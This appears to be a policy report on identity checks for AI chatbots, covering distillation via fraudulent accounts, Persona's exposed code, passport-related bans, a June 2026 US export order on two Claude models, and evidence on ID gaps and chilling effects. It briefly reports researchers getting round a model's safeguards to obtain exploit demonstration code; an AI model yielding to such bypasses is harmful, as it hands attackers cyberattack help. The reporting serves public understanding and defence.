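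### The 24,000 fake accounts

The most detailed public evidence that false accounts are a serious problem comes from Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, the company accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic says these campaigns broke its terms of service and its regional restrictions.

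Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was about 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a typical account may not have looked suspicious by itself. Many of the accounts belonged to resellers. One reseller ran a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests.

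These are one company's accusations against its competitors. None of the three labs had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic bases its attributions on specific evidence, including internet addresses, request patterns and reports from other companies, but it hasn't published the underlying data. It also has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying Claude.

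Anthropic argues that distillation is also a safety problem, because a copied model is unlikely to keep safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. This is plausible, especially for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release, but the harm is indirect. The February disclosure is much stronger evidence of mass copying than of people using fake accounts to build weapons.

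### Whether ID checks would have stopped them

Anthropic found the campaigns without collecting passports, by noticing accounts that shared payment methods, sent similar prompts and were active at coordinated times. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. In response, it built more software to detect such patterns and shared technical clues with other AI companies and cloud providers. It also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, which fraudsters had exploited most. The Claude ID checks followed seven weeks later, though Anthropic hasn't said publicly that distillation was the reason.

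A strict ID rule could still have made the copying harder. If every account needed its own person, 24,000 accounts would require 24,000 people. Under OpenAI's original 90-day rule, one ID could verify about four organisations a year, so around 6,000 people would have been enough. Under the strict rule, a company that could find only 100 willing people would have to put about 160,000 exchanges through each account, and that much traffic is easier to notice. An ID check may help most by forcing abuse into fewer accounts, even if it never reveals who is behind them.

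Resellers weaken this argument. A reseller can pass a check honestly and then serve customers whom the AI company never sees. Its heavy traffic also looks normal for a business with many users. The copying also went through Anthropic's API and outside cloud platforms, while the July privacy policy covers only consumer accounts. Unless the cloud platforms checked their customers just as strictly, fraudsters could move there.

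ID checks do even less against a lone attacker, who may need only one account. The selfie makes a stolen passport harder to use, but it can't stop someone from passing the check and then handing the account to someone else. An attacker can also avoid the check by downloading an open-weight model. For this kind of misuse, the model's own refusals probably matter more than the customer's name. A verified name might deter some people and, if it were real, would help the police afterwards. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, called OpenAI's verification a "baby step" that could give people a "false sense of security", IT Brew reported.

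Neither company appears to have published evidence that its ID checks reduced abuse. In February 2026, ten months after introducing verification, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Some of that activity may have happened before the checks began or involved services that required no ID, so it doesn't prove the checks failed. To evaluate the checks, the companies would need to publish how many fraudulent accounts they found before and after introducing them, and how many honest customers they turned away. A count of banned accounts alone wouldn't be enough, since it could fall because abuse had declined or because abusers had become harder to find.

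### What researchers found in Persona's code

On 16 February 2026, a security researcher known as Celeste and two others reported that Persona had left readable source code for its dashboard on an open web server. They found 2,456 files describing 269 kinds of check. Some checks compared a person's selfie with photos of politicians, and others searched for news linking the person to subjects such as terrorism or espionage. The software could also file suspicious activity reports with FinCEN, as US banks must. Public records showed that Persona had been running a server named "openai-watchlistdb" since November 2023, well over a year before OpenAI announced its ID checks.

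In *Post-incident review* (Harris, 2026), Persona's security director replied that the files were a readable version of code that users' browsers download anyway. Harris wrote that they came from a test server with no customer data, which Persona shut down 24 minutes after its security team learned of the report. Harris also acknowledged that Persona had no clear policy on publishing such files from test systems. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, told Gioino that the 269 checks are options and that no client necessarily needs all of them (*Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, 2026).

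Song also answered questions by email, and *the watchers, pt. 2* (Celeste, 2026) published the exchange in full. Song wrote that the OpenAI server compared users' names, birth dates and countries with public sanctions and warning lists, and that it didn't process faces or keep any data. Song also wrote that Persona sent nothing about OpenAI's users to FinCEN. Celeste could confirm that the server existed and how long it had been running, but had only Song's word for the rest.

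This was much less serious than the Discord breach, since nobody has shown that any user's documents leaked. The list of what Persona's software can do is also little evidence of what OpenAI uses. The sanctions screening, which Song confirmed, is more important. US sanctions law forbids companies to do business with people on certain lists, but it doesn't require a chatbot company to screen every user in a particular way. Song said such screening was common among large companies that worry about compliance and their reputation. OpenAI was therefore already using basic personal details to screen people before it asked any of them for a passport.

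Song added that more than 99% of matches against Persona's lists of sanctioned people and politicians are false. The software has only a name, a birth date and a country to compare, so a high error rate isn't surprising. Persona offers some clients an optional face comparison to clear people matched by mistake, though Song says OpenAI doesn't use it. The option could spare many people a delay, but it means an inaccurate check can become a reason to collect more sensitive data.

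Song put OpenAI's retention period at one year, within Persona's three-year maximum. That period is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's newer limit of one account per person, because OpenAI can't enforce the limit after the records are deleted. OpenAI may have changed the period since February, or the limit may lapse after a year.

### The Russian passport complaints

In October 2026, Claude users complained that Anthropic had blocked their accounts immediately after they submitted Russian passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa who used Claude for work. Anthropic had charged him for a subscription two days before the ban. Users in Georgia and Armenia reported similar bans. Another user could still export old conversations but couldn't get the account back on appeal.

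Anthropic hasn't commented on the complaints. Its published rules depend on location and ownership, not citizenship. Claude is available in New Zealand but not in Russia or China, and Anthropic also refuses to sell access to subsidiaries of Chinese companies, wherever they are based. These rules don't bar a Russian citizen who lives in a supported country.

One possible explanation is that Anthropic rejects Russian passports because they are Russian. The timing fits, but some users with Chinese passports passed the check, so Anthropic probably doesn't reject every passport from an unsupported country. It could still have a rule that applies only to Russia.

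Anthropic might also treat a passport as one clue to where someone lives. In early October there were reports that it had blocked people who used VPNs to reach Claude from Russia and other unsupported places. A Russian living abroad who also uses a VPN could be hard for software to distinguish from these users. Users told Meduza that the bans affected Russians abroad who had no residence permit, which would fit this explanation, though the man in New Zealand had a visa.

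The passport may have had little to do with the bans. Anthropic says it checks accounts that it has already flagged, so some of these users may have been close to a ban before they uploaded anything. In a letter to a user in Georgia, Anthropic referred to "a large number of signals" that its staff had reviewed, but it didn't say what the user had done wrong, and the letter may be a standard text. People who passed with a Russian passport would also have had little reason to post about it, so the complaints can't show how many passed.

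Whether the rejections are function creep depends on the reason for them. If Anthropic is rejecting people for their citizenship, it has turned a check that supposedly only confirms who they are into a nationality test without announcing it, which would closely fit Koops's definition. Using the passport to judge location would be closer to the stated purpose, since Anthropic lists unsupported locations among its reasons for bans. But a passport is poor evidence of location because it shows citizenship, not where the holder lives. If the accounts were already in trouble for other reasons, there was no function creep.

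Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing the reasons for its bans and how many holders of each country's passports passed and failed. For now, a user who receives a letter like the one sent to Georgia has to appeal without knowing whether to send proof of address, explain their use of a VPN or defend something they asked Claude.

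## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Claude models

Anthropic's published rules don't exclude anyone from Claude because of their citizenship. But in June 2026, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic didn't know its users' nationalities, so it turned off both models for everyone. The government withdrew the order 18 days after issuing it.

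### From the launch to the withdrawal

Anthropic released the models on 9 June. Like the later 5.2 versions, they shared one underlying model. The public could use Fable, which had stronger safeguards, but only a small group of organisations working on cyber defence could use Mythos.

Anthropic received the order in a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", including those employed by the company. Anthropic disabled both models that night and kept its other models running. Its technical staff met officials at the department on 15 June, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

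The Commerce Department eased the restrictions on Mythos first. In a second letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter left the restrictions on Fable unchanged, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

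On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the order for both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) quotes the letter as saying a licence was "no longer required". Anthropic confirmed the withdrawal the same day in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

### How a conversation can count as an export

The order relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which control exports of physical goods, software and "technology" (information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item) from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, usually publishes a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, with no public comment period. The government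 had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

Under the "deemed export" rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled chip designs in a Seattle office, for example, the employer has exported them to India. US citizens and permanent residents (green card holders) don't count as foreign persons.

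It is much less clear that using a chatbot counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Fable users receive answers but never see the model's source code or parameters. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology isn't a release. It took a similar view in its earlier opinions on cloud services, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

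The deemed-export rule leaves out compiled programs, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from them to the source code. By that logic, each use of a model shouldn't count as a release, even if the government argues that rivals can slowly copy the model's abilities by training on its answers, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's authority plausible and suggested another argument for it, that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contained the information someone needed to build or use a cyberattack tool. That argument would support controls on dangerous answers, but it would only weakly support stopping a Canadian from asking Fable for help with a spreadsheet.

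The letter's scope was also odd because it covered people of every foreign nationality, even though one of the two provisions it cited concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, a week before Lutnick withdrew the order.

### Why a ban on foreigners shut out Americans

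To obey the order without turning the models off, Anthropic would have had to know whether each user was a US citizen or a permanent resident. An IP address gives a rough location, which might have helped with users abroad, but it can't distinguish a German student in Boston from their American roommate.

A company in this position can either shut everyone out or check everyone, including the people the rule doesn't restrict. Age limits create the same problem, but a nationality rule is harder to apply because software can't estimate citizenship from a selfie the way it can estimate age.

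Anthropic said it shut everyone out because the order took effect at once and it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The company had said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Even at a million checks a day, verifying 200 million people would have taken more than six months.

Anthropic's existing ID check wouldn't have been enough to enforce the order. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* explains that the check accepts driver's licences, which foreigners on visas can hold. A passport shows citizenship, but a French passport doesn't show whether its holder has a green card. A check that matched the order would have had to require a US passport or other evidence of citizenship or permanent residence, and many Americans don't have a passport.

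Business users' nationality would have been even harder to check. A company may connect Claude to its own software through the model API, so the person typing a request may have no account with Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that a foreign employee could reach a restricted model indirectly through a coding tool or an automated agent. Anthropic would have had to rely on its customers to check their own employees' nationalities.

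The letter of 26 June named approved organisations and exempted their foreign employees, so nobody had to check those employees' nationality. This probably helps explain why Mythos returned before Fable, although Mythos had fewer safeguards. Mythos had a small number of known users, but Fable was open to the public, so officials couldn't have written such a list for it.

### Why the order didn't cause Anthropic's ID policy

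Anthropic's ID checks began in April, and it published its new identity-verification policy the day before the two models came out, according to a copy kept by ConductAtlas (2026). While the models were offline, Techzine and others linked the policy to the order, although both the checks and the policy predated it.

Gizmodo reported that Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar also said the policy was unrelated to the release of Fable or Mythos. The policy would have been a poor way to comply with the order anyway, because it covers only consumer accounts, while the order also applied to businesses and developers.

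### The dispute over the danger

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said this amounted to the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused.

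Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler confirmed that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed it and said the law didn't require them to.

Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the flaws were minor and already known. It later reported that every model it tested, including the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It warned that if the government treated every narrow bypass this way, AI companies could hardly release new models. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

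These claims come from a company that wanted its product restored, but outside experts mostly agreed with it. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

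Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House were more cautious. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked which technical tests supported the order and whether officials had applied the same standard to other models. Based on the public evidence, Anthropic has the better argument about this particular bypass, though officials may have had classified evidence that would change that conclusion.

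A nationality rule would have been a strange remedy even if the bypass was as dangerous as Sacks said. The same prompts work for an American criminal, and a foreign spy could use an American's account. The most likely reason for the rule is that Commerce could act quickly under export law, which restricts foreigners' access to technology.

Anthropic's eventual fix was to train a new filter for all users, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter works without a user's name, but it blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data, including their conversations, for 30 days so that it can investigate bypasses. This reduces privacy even for customers who would never have to show a passport.

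### OpenAI's approved customers

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order that set out a voluntary process for vetting advanced models. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), AI companies could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

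The order says that its section on AI models doesn't authorise a mandatory licence for releasing them. But this limit applies only to that section, and Commerce used a different law when it demanded a licence from Anthropic.

Agencies were still designing the voluntary system when OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered the model to about 20 customers, whom it didn't name. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had told the government which customers were taking part. According to Park (2026), in *The Federal Gate*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer". Altman's version gives officials considerably more power, because they would decide who got access instead of only being told who had it.

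OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that officials were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the administration then approved a general release, which began on 9 July.

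| Arrangement | Who could use the model | What the company needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of 12 June on Fable and Mythos | In theory, US citizens and permanent residents in the United States; in practice, nobody | Each user's citizenship or residence status, and location |
| Letter of 26 June on Mythos | Listed organisations, including their foreign employees | Whether the user worked for a listed organisation |
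| GPT-5.6 Sol preview, from 26 June to 9 July | About 20 approved customers | Whether officials had approved the customer |
| Letter of 30 June on Fable and Mythos | Anyone Anthropic chose to serve | Nothing about nationality |

Approving 20 organisations intrudes much less on ordinary users' privacy than checking hundreds of millions of passports, but those users have to wait for the model. The government, but not the public, also knows who has the newest technology. Officials could hardly approve customers one by one for a product that millions of people use, so if this system lasted, it would either keep the model from most people or require a faster way to screen them.

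### Whether any duty to check nationality remained

After the withdrawal, Anthropic had no duty to check nationality for Fable or Mythos, because the letter of 30 June expressly covered deemed exports as well as ordinary ones. In return, Baran reports, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. None of these commitments requires it to ask where a user comes from. Mythos at first remained limited to approved organisations, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners.

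Commerce reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's voluntary path. A company that already knew its users' citizenship could respond to another such order by excluding only foreign nationals and keeping its American customers.

That gives AI companies a commercial reason to collect information that no current rule on these models requires. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said it is doing so, and Anthropic hasn't explained the later complaints about Russian passports. But in June Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. It also recommended reviewing compliance for every frontier model, in case the government restricted others.

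## Who is shut out and who holds back

If AI companies asked every user for a passport or driver's licence, they would shut out some people who have neither. Others might pass the check but avoid asking a chatbot about their health or politics. Surveys give a rough count of people without ID. The number who hold back is much harder to measure, and most of the evidence is about how people use web search and Wikipedia.

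### People without the right document

More than 800 million people, or one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to World Bank estimates reported by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership. The number was 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017. These figures are rough because no single agreed measure covers both adults and children, as the World Bank's *Identification for Development (ID4D) Global Dataset* acknowledges.

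Far fewer than the 800 million people without legal identity would lose access to a chatbot, though. Many of them are children whose births were never registered, according to Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*, and many of the adults probably have no reliable internet connection. In low- and middle-income countries, 95% of adults now have ID. The gaps are largest in sub-Saharan Africa, where fewer than 70% of adults have ID in eight countries, including Tanzania and Uganda. The most common obstacles are the cost of an ID and the travel needed to get one, according to Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says*.

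The best US figures come from research on voting. In a 2023 survey of 2,386 adult citizens, Rothschild, Novey and Hanmer (2024, *Who Lacks ID in America Today*) found that about 9%, equivalent to 20.8 million people, had no current driver's licence. The Center for Democracy and Civic Engagement's *Who Couldn't Verify Their Citizenship and Identity if SAVE America Act Passed* estimates that 34.5 million people have neither a licence nor a state ID card, or have one that doesn't show their current name and address. Only 2.6 million have no government photo ID.

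For AI companies, the relevant number is probably much closer to 2.6 million than to 34.5 million, because a check that matches a face to a document can work even if the address is out of date, and people without a licence may have a passport. But 2.6 million is about 1% of adult citizens, so the estimate probably rests on fewer than 30 people in the survey. It also leaves out noncitizens living in the United States.

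People without a licence are disproportionately young and poor. In California, 35% of citizens aged 18 to 24 have no current licence, compared with 8% of older adults, according to VoteRiders, a group that helps Americans get ID to vote. The share is 34% among people who earn under $30,000 a year, 2% among those who earn over $100,000, and 22% among people with disabilities. The Movement Advancement Project, a think tank that works on LGBTQ equality, estimates that 68% of transgender people nationwide lack a licence that is both valid and accurate.

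Having a document doesn't guarantee access either, as the Claude users who complained about their Russian passports discovered.

### Who has to prove their age twice

Estimating age from a selfie could help people who have no document, but only if the software recognises them as adults. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tests such software for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. By August 2025 its results covered 33 algorithms. On photos of people aged 18 to 24 taken in immigration offices, the average error ranged from 2.2 to 5.9 years.

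An error of two years matters a great deal for a 19-year-old, so Ofcom wants services to set a challenge age such as 25. The table shows what would happen with four of the algorithms if only people who appeared to be at least 25 could pass without other proof.

| Developer (latest version tested) | 17-year-olds who wrongly pass | 18-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds who pass | All adults sent to another check |
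|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 1.9% | 3.0% | 10.2% | 14.0% |
| Regula | 2.4% | 4.0% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| Yoti | 6.7% | 8.7% | 24.2% | 9.2% |
| Unissey | 19.1% | 25.2% | 42.4% | 9.1% |

Regula's algorithm is the best at stopping 17-year-olds, but 96% of 18-year-olds would also need a second form of proof, usually a document. People aged 40 would rarely need one. Young adults are also the group least likely to have a driver's licence, so some would fail both checks.

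Errors also differ by sex and birthplace. They were almost always larger for female faces, and NIST says the reasons are unknown. Yoti's latest algorithm wrongly passed 5.6% of girls aged 14 to 17 and 0.8% of boys the same age. Among 17-year-olds, Regula's algorithm passed 9% of girls born in West Africa and 0% of boys born in Eastern Europe.

These errors leave some girls with less protection, but they also make it easier for women just over the age limit to pass. Regula's software passed 14% of 18-year-old West African women and 0.2% of 18-year-old Eastern European men. An average error can't show this difference because it counts overestimates and underestimates the same way.

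Hanaoka and colleagues used region of birth because they thought inferring skin tone from photos was technically unreliable. Australia's 2025 trial of age-assurance technology did classify people by skin tone. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial, Part D* (2025) reports an average error of 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin, 2.60 for the middle group and 3.01 for the darkest.

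The trial's organisers considered these differences acceptable under the "four-fifths rule", which US regulators devised to detect discrimination in hiring. They divided each group's error by the average for all three groups and accepted any ratio between 0.80 and 1.25. The darkest-skinned group's ratio was 1.11, but its error was 18% larger than the lightest-skinned group's. The test also doesn't measure how many people in either group the software would wrongly block, which the organisers suggested looking at next.

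The evidence on Indigenous Australians is weaker. *Age Assurance Technology Trial, Part A*, the main report, lists broadly consistent performance for Indigenous people among its headline findings, but Part D reports that the samples for such subgroups were inadequate. A Guardian analysis of the trial's data found the software less accurate for people with Indigenous or south-east Asian backgrounds, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*.

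Separating 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds, as the UK's planned social media ban requires, is harder still. When the Australian trial set the limit at 16 with no margin for error, the software wrongly passed 73% of 15-year-olds and blocked 14% of 16-year-olds. (The trial's text gives 8.5% for the 16-year-olds, which doesn't match its own table.) The figures exclude two companies whose software did consistently badly at this age.

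Persona also took part in the trial, and its average error ranged from 0.86 to 3.31 years across groups of people. In May 2026, NIST's tests showed both errors and demographic gaps shrinking among the newest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Still, more training data can't eliminate these errors entirely, because some 18-year-olds look older or younger than 18.

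### A million false alarms

Screening for dangerous users has a more basic problem, which is that there are so few of them. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a chatbot has 100 million users and 1,000 of them are dangerous. A screen catches all 1,000 and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else:

99,999,000 × 1% = 999,990

The company has now flagged about a million innocent people, and only one flagged user in a thousand is dangerous. A screen that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would still flag ten innocent people for every dangerous user. There are fewer false alarms per real case when the target is more common. Anthropic attributed 24,000 fraudulent accounts to Chinese AI companies. If that many of the 100 million accounts were fraudulent, a 1% error rate would produce about 42 false alarms for each fraudulent account.

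How much harm this does depends largely on appeals. If the company restores a million innocent users' accounts after two days, they lose two million days of access in total, but if it takes three weeks, they lose 21 million. Reviewing a million appeals at ten minutes each would take about 80 people a year. A company might prefer to leave some of the accounts closed, as banks do with some small customers.

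An automated ID check could clear most of the queue, since most of the million could pass one in minutes. But if 1% had no photo ID, 10,000 innocent people would still be locked out. Most of the dangerous users could probably pass too, so the check would help innocent users more than it would help identify dangerous ones.

### What people stopped reading after 2013

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid doing something lawful because they fear being watched or identified. The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, had taken from the US National Security Agency. Because millions of people learned at about the same time that the government might be collecting records of their online activity, researchers could compare behaviour before and after the news.

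Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney chose the articles using a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security monitored on social media. The study used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend to the months before an event and another to the months after it. If the event affected views, the second trend should start at a different level or have a different slope.

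Views of the Wikipedia articles Penney studied had been rising, but in June 2013 they dropped by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation, and then continued to fall. Penney found no similar change in comparison groups of articles on other subjects, so a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic is an unlikely explanation.

The main weakness is that the news also affects what people read about terrorism. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest just before the Snowden stories, and that interest would have faded anyway. The data cover only 17 months before June and 15 from then on, so one or two unusual months can noticeably change the trend. The view counts also can't show who stopped reading, or why.

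Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, first circulated in 2014, used Google Trends data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. Separate groups of people rated how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government or to embarrass them in front of a friend. Marthews and Tucker then tested whether searches for the sensitive terms fell relative to the others.

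In the United States, searches fell mainly for terms that people thought could get them into trouble with the government. In other countries, searches for personally sensitive terms fell too. An early version of the study estimated a fall of about 2.2 points on Google's 100-point scale for the riskiest terms, which is much smaller than Penney's result. Google Trends shows a term's relative popularity, so the figure doesn't measure how many searches people avoided. Other events in 2013 could also have affected some terms more than others.

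Together, the two studies are good evidence that some people avoided sensitive subjects after June 2013, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Neither study tested an ID check. Wikipedia's readers didn't have to show a passport, and most of them didn't log in. A chatbot that has a user's passport and a transcript of every question could deter people more, because the link to their name is certain. It could also deter them less, because the Snowden stories were in the news for months, whereas a user might forget a two-minute selfie check within a week.

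### What people tell chatbots

No one appears to have published an experiment that required ID from a random half of a chatbot's users and then compared what the two halves asked. The available research is about privacy more generally, and its findings are mixed.

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of survey respondents considered chatbot data sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents rated it more sensitive than email contents but less sensitive than phone conversations. They objected most to companies sharing it without consent or without anonymizing it.

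Yet people often behave as if they didn't mind. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), eight of the ten people observed doing tasks with a chatbot showed no sign of thinking about how to protect sensitive information. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost everyone interviewed said they told a chatbot more when it seemed to understand them. One participant had talked to a chatbot at length about the death of their father. Most participants took no steps to protect their privacy during these conversations.

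*Disclose with Care* (2026) also found that people shared too much, in an experiment where a chatbot interviewed 188 participants about a sensitive topic. The paper suggests that chatbots' apparent anonymity may make people more willing to talk. If so, removing that anonymity should make them less willing, but the experiment didn't test this. It varied only whether participants could edit their answers afterwards, and whether AI helped them do so.

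The ten-person study hints at how an ID check might affect what people share. When the researchers added a panel that pointed out sensitive details, all the participants noticed them, and some began removing them by hand. Many people may share freely because nothing reminds them that a company is keeping a record. A request for a passport would strongly remind them of this, at least on the day it arrives.

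The effect would probably be largest among people with the most to lose. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) studied how LGBTQ+ people use chatbots for advice on health and relationships. Some who had not come out valued a chatbot because it felt more private than talking to a person. Others held back, including one who feared it was "somehow hooked up to the government trying to track transgender people" and another who worried that a record of his conversations could out him. The study didn't require ID, so it can't show how many would stop asking if a chatbot did. Transgender people are also among the least likely to have an accurate licence, so a check could exclude some of them and discourage others from asking.

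An average across all users could easily hide an identity check's effect on a small group. If a check made no difference to 98% of people but stopped the other 2% from asking about an illness or an abusive partner, total use of the chatbot would hardly change.

### Whether verified users behave better

Identification can also have benefits. If South Korea's real-name rule did reduce swearing on the portal that Cho and Kim studied, some people who would otherwise have stayed away might have spoken because the forum was less hostile.

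This may apply less to chatbots. People on a forum or a dating site benefit when the strangers they meet have passed a check, but most conversations with a chatbot involve nobody else. Verification could still make users more confident that a company keeps out fraudsters, and they might ask more questions if the company gave verified adults franker answers. There is little direct evidence for either effect. In the Australian trial, 80% of the people who tried Yoti's face check said they were satisfied or very satisfied, but they were taking part in a test, and their satisfaction with a selfie check doesn't show that they would be willing to discuss an illness afterwards.

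AI companies could measure who is shut out and who holds back better than outside researchers can. A company planning identity checks for a group of users could delay the checks for a randomly chosen half, then compare how often each half asked about health, law or politics. It would have to include users who left. It would also have to sort private conversations by subject, and users who learned of that might hold back because of the sorting rather than the identity check.

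## Why some identity checks spread and others stayed narrow

The evidence on whether checks spread has to come from comparing cases, because nobody can run a randomised experiment with a country's identity laws. The table compares the eight cases covered so far on the five questions from the opening section.

| Check | What is it for? | Who must pass? | What data does it use? | Who receives the data? | What does refusing cost? |
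|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank identification | Catching financial crime | Anyone who opens an account | Name, birth date, address, ID number | The bank; investigators on request | The account |
| South Korea's real-name rule | Reducing online abuse | People who post on large sites | Name and national ID number | Sites and credit agencies; investigators on request | The right to post there |
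| UK age checks | Protecting children | People who want restricted content | Often a face scan; sometimes a card or ID | Usually a vendor | The content |
| US state age laws | Protecting children | Site visitors, app-store users or device owners | From a typed birth date to an ID | Sites, app stores or developers | The site or app, or adult settings |
| EU age app | Proving age privately | People who choose the app | A document at set-up, then only "over 18" | The issuer sees the document; sites see the result | Finding another way to prove age |
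| US rule on remote computing | Keeping computing power from companies in listed countries | Companies that rent it in bulk | Headquarters and ownership | Data centres; officials who grant licences | The computing power |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's ID checks | Preventing misuse | Some developers and selected users | ID and selfie | Persona; sometimes the AI company | A new model, or the whole account |
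| June 2026 order on Claude | Keeping two models from foreigners | In theory, every user | Citizenship or residence status | Anthropic, had it collected them | Both models |

### Three kinds of spread

An identity check can spread to more people, to new purposes, or into a technical layer that many services share. These kinds of spread don't always happen together. South Korea's rule stopped applying to private websites in 2012, but the number of agencies that verify identities there grew afterwards.

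Identity checks most often spread by covering more people. This happened with bank identification, the Korean rule, the UK and US age laws and OpenAI's verification. Most of this expansion happened openly, through new laws or published rules.

Identity checks spread to new purposes less often. The clearest example is the use of US banks' identity checks in immigration policy. South Korea also reused its identity codes to deliver official notices. The bans behind the complaints about Russian passports might be a third example, but Anthropic hasn't explained them.

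Shared layers include Persona's service, California's age signal and the Korean agencies. They may do no harm by themselves, but they make it easier for anyone to add another check.

### How one step makes the next more likely

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the American law professor Eugene Volokh tried to replace the slippery slope metaphor with specific causes. He uses the term for any decision that someone might like but that makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a decision that person opposes. A clear line between the two decisions protects against this only if later voters and judges choose to draw it in the same place.

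**A first step can lower the cost of the next.** Volokh imagines a city deciding whether to install street cameras. Of its voters, 20% want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. But 30% of the people in the last two groups think cameras cost too much. The votes then come out as follows:

- Cameras with face recognition, proposed at the start: 70% of 60% = 42%, so the proposal fails.
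- Cameras alone: 70% of 80% = 56%, so the proposal passes.
- Face recognition, once the city has paid for the cameras: 60%, so it passes too.

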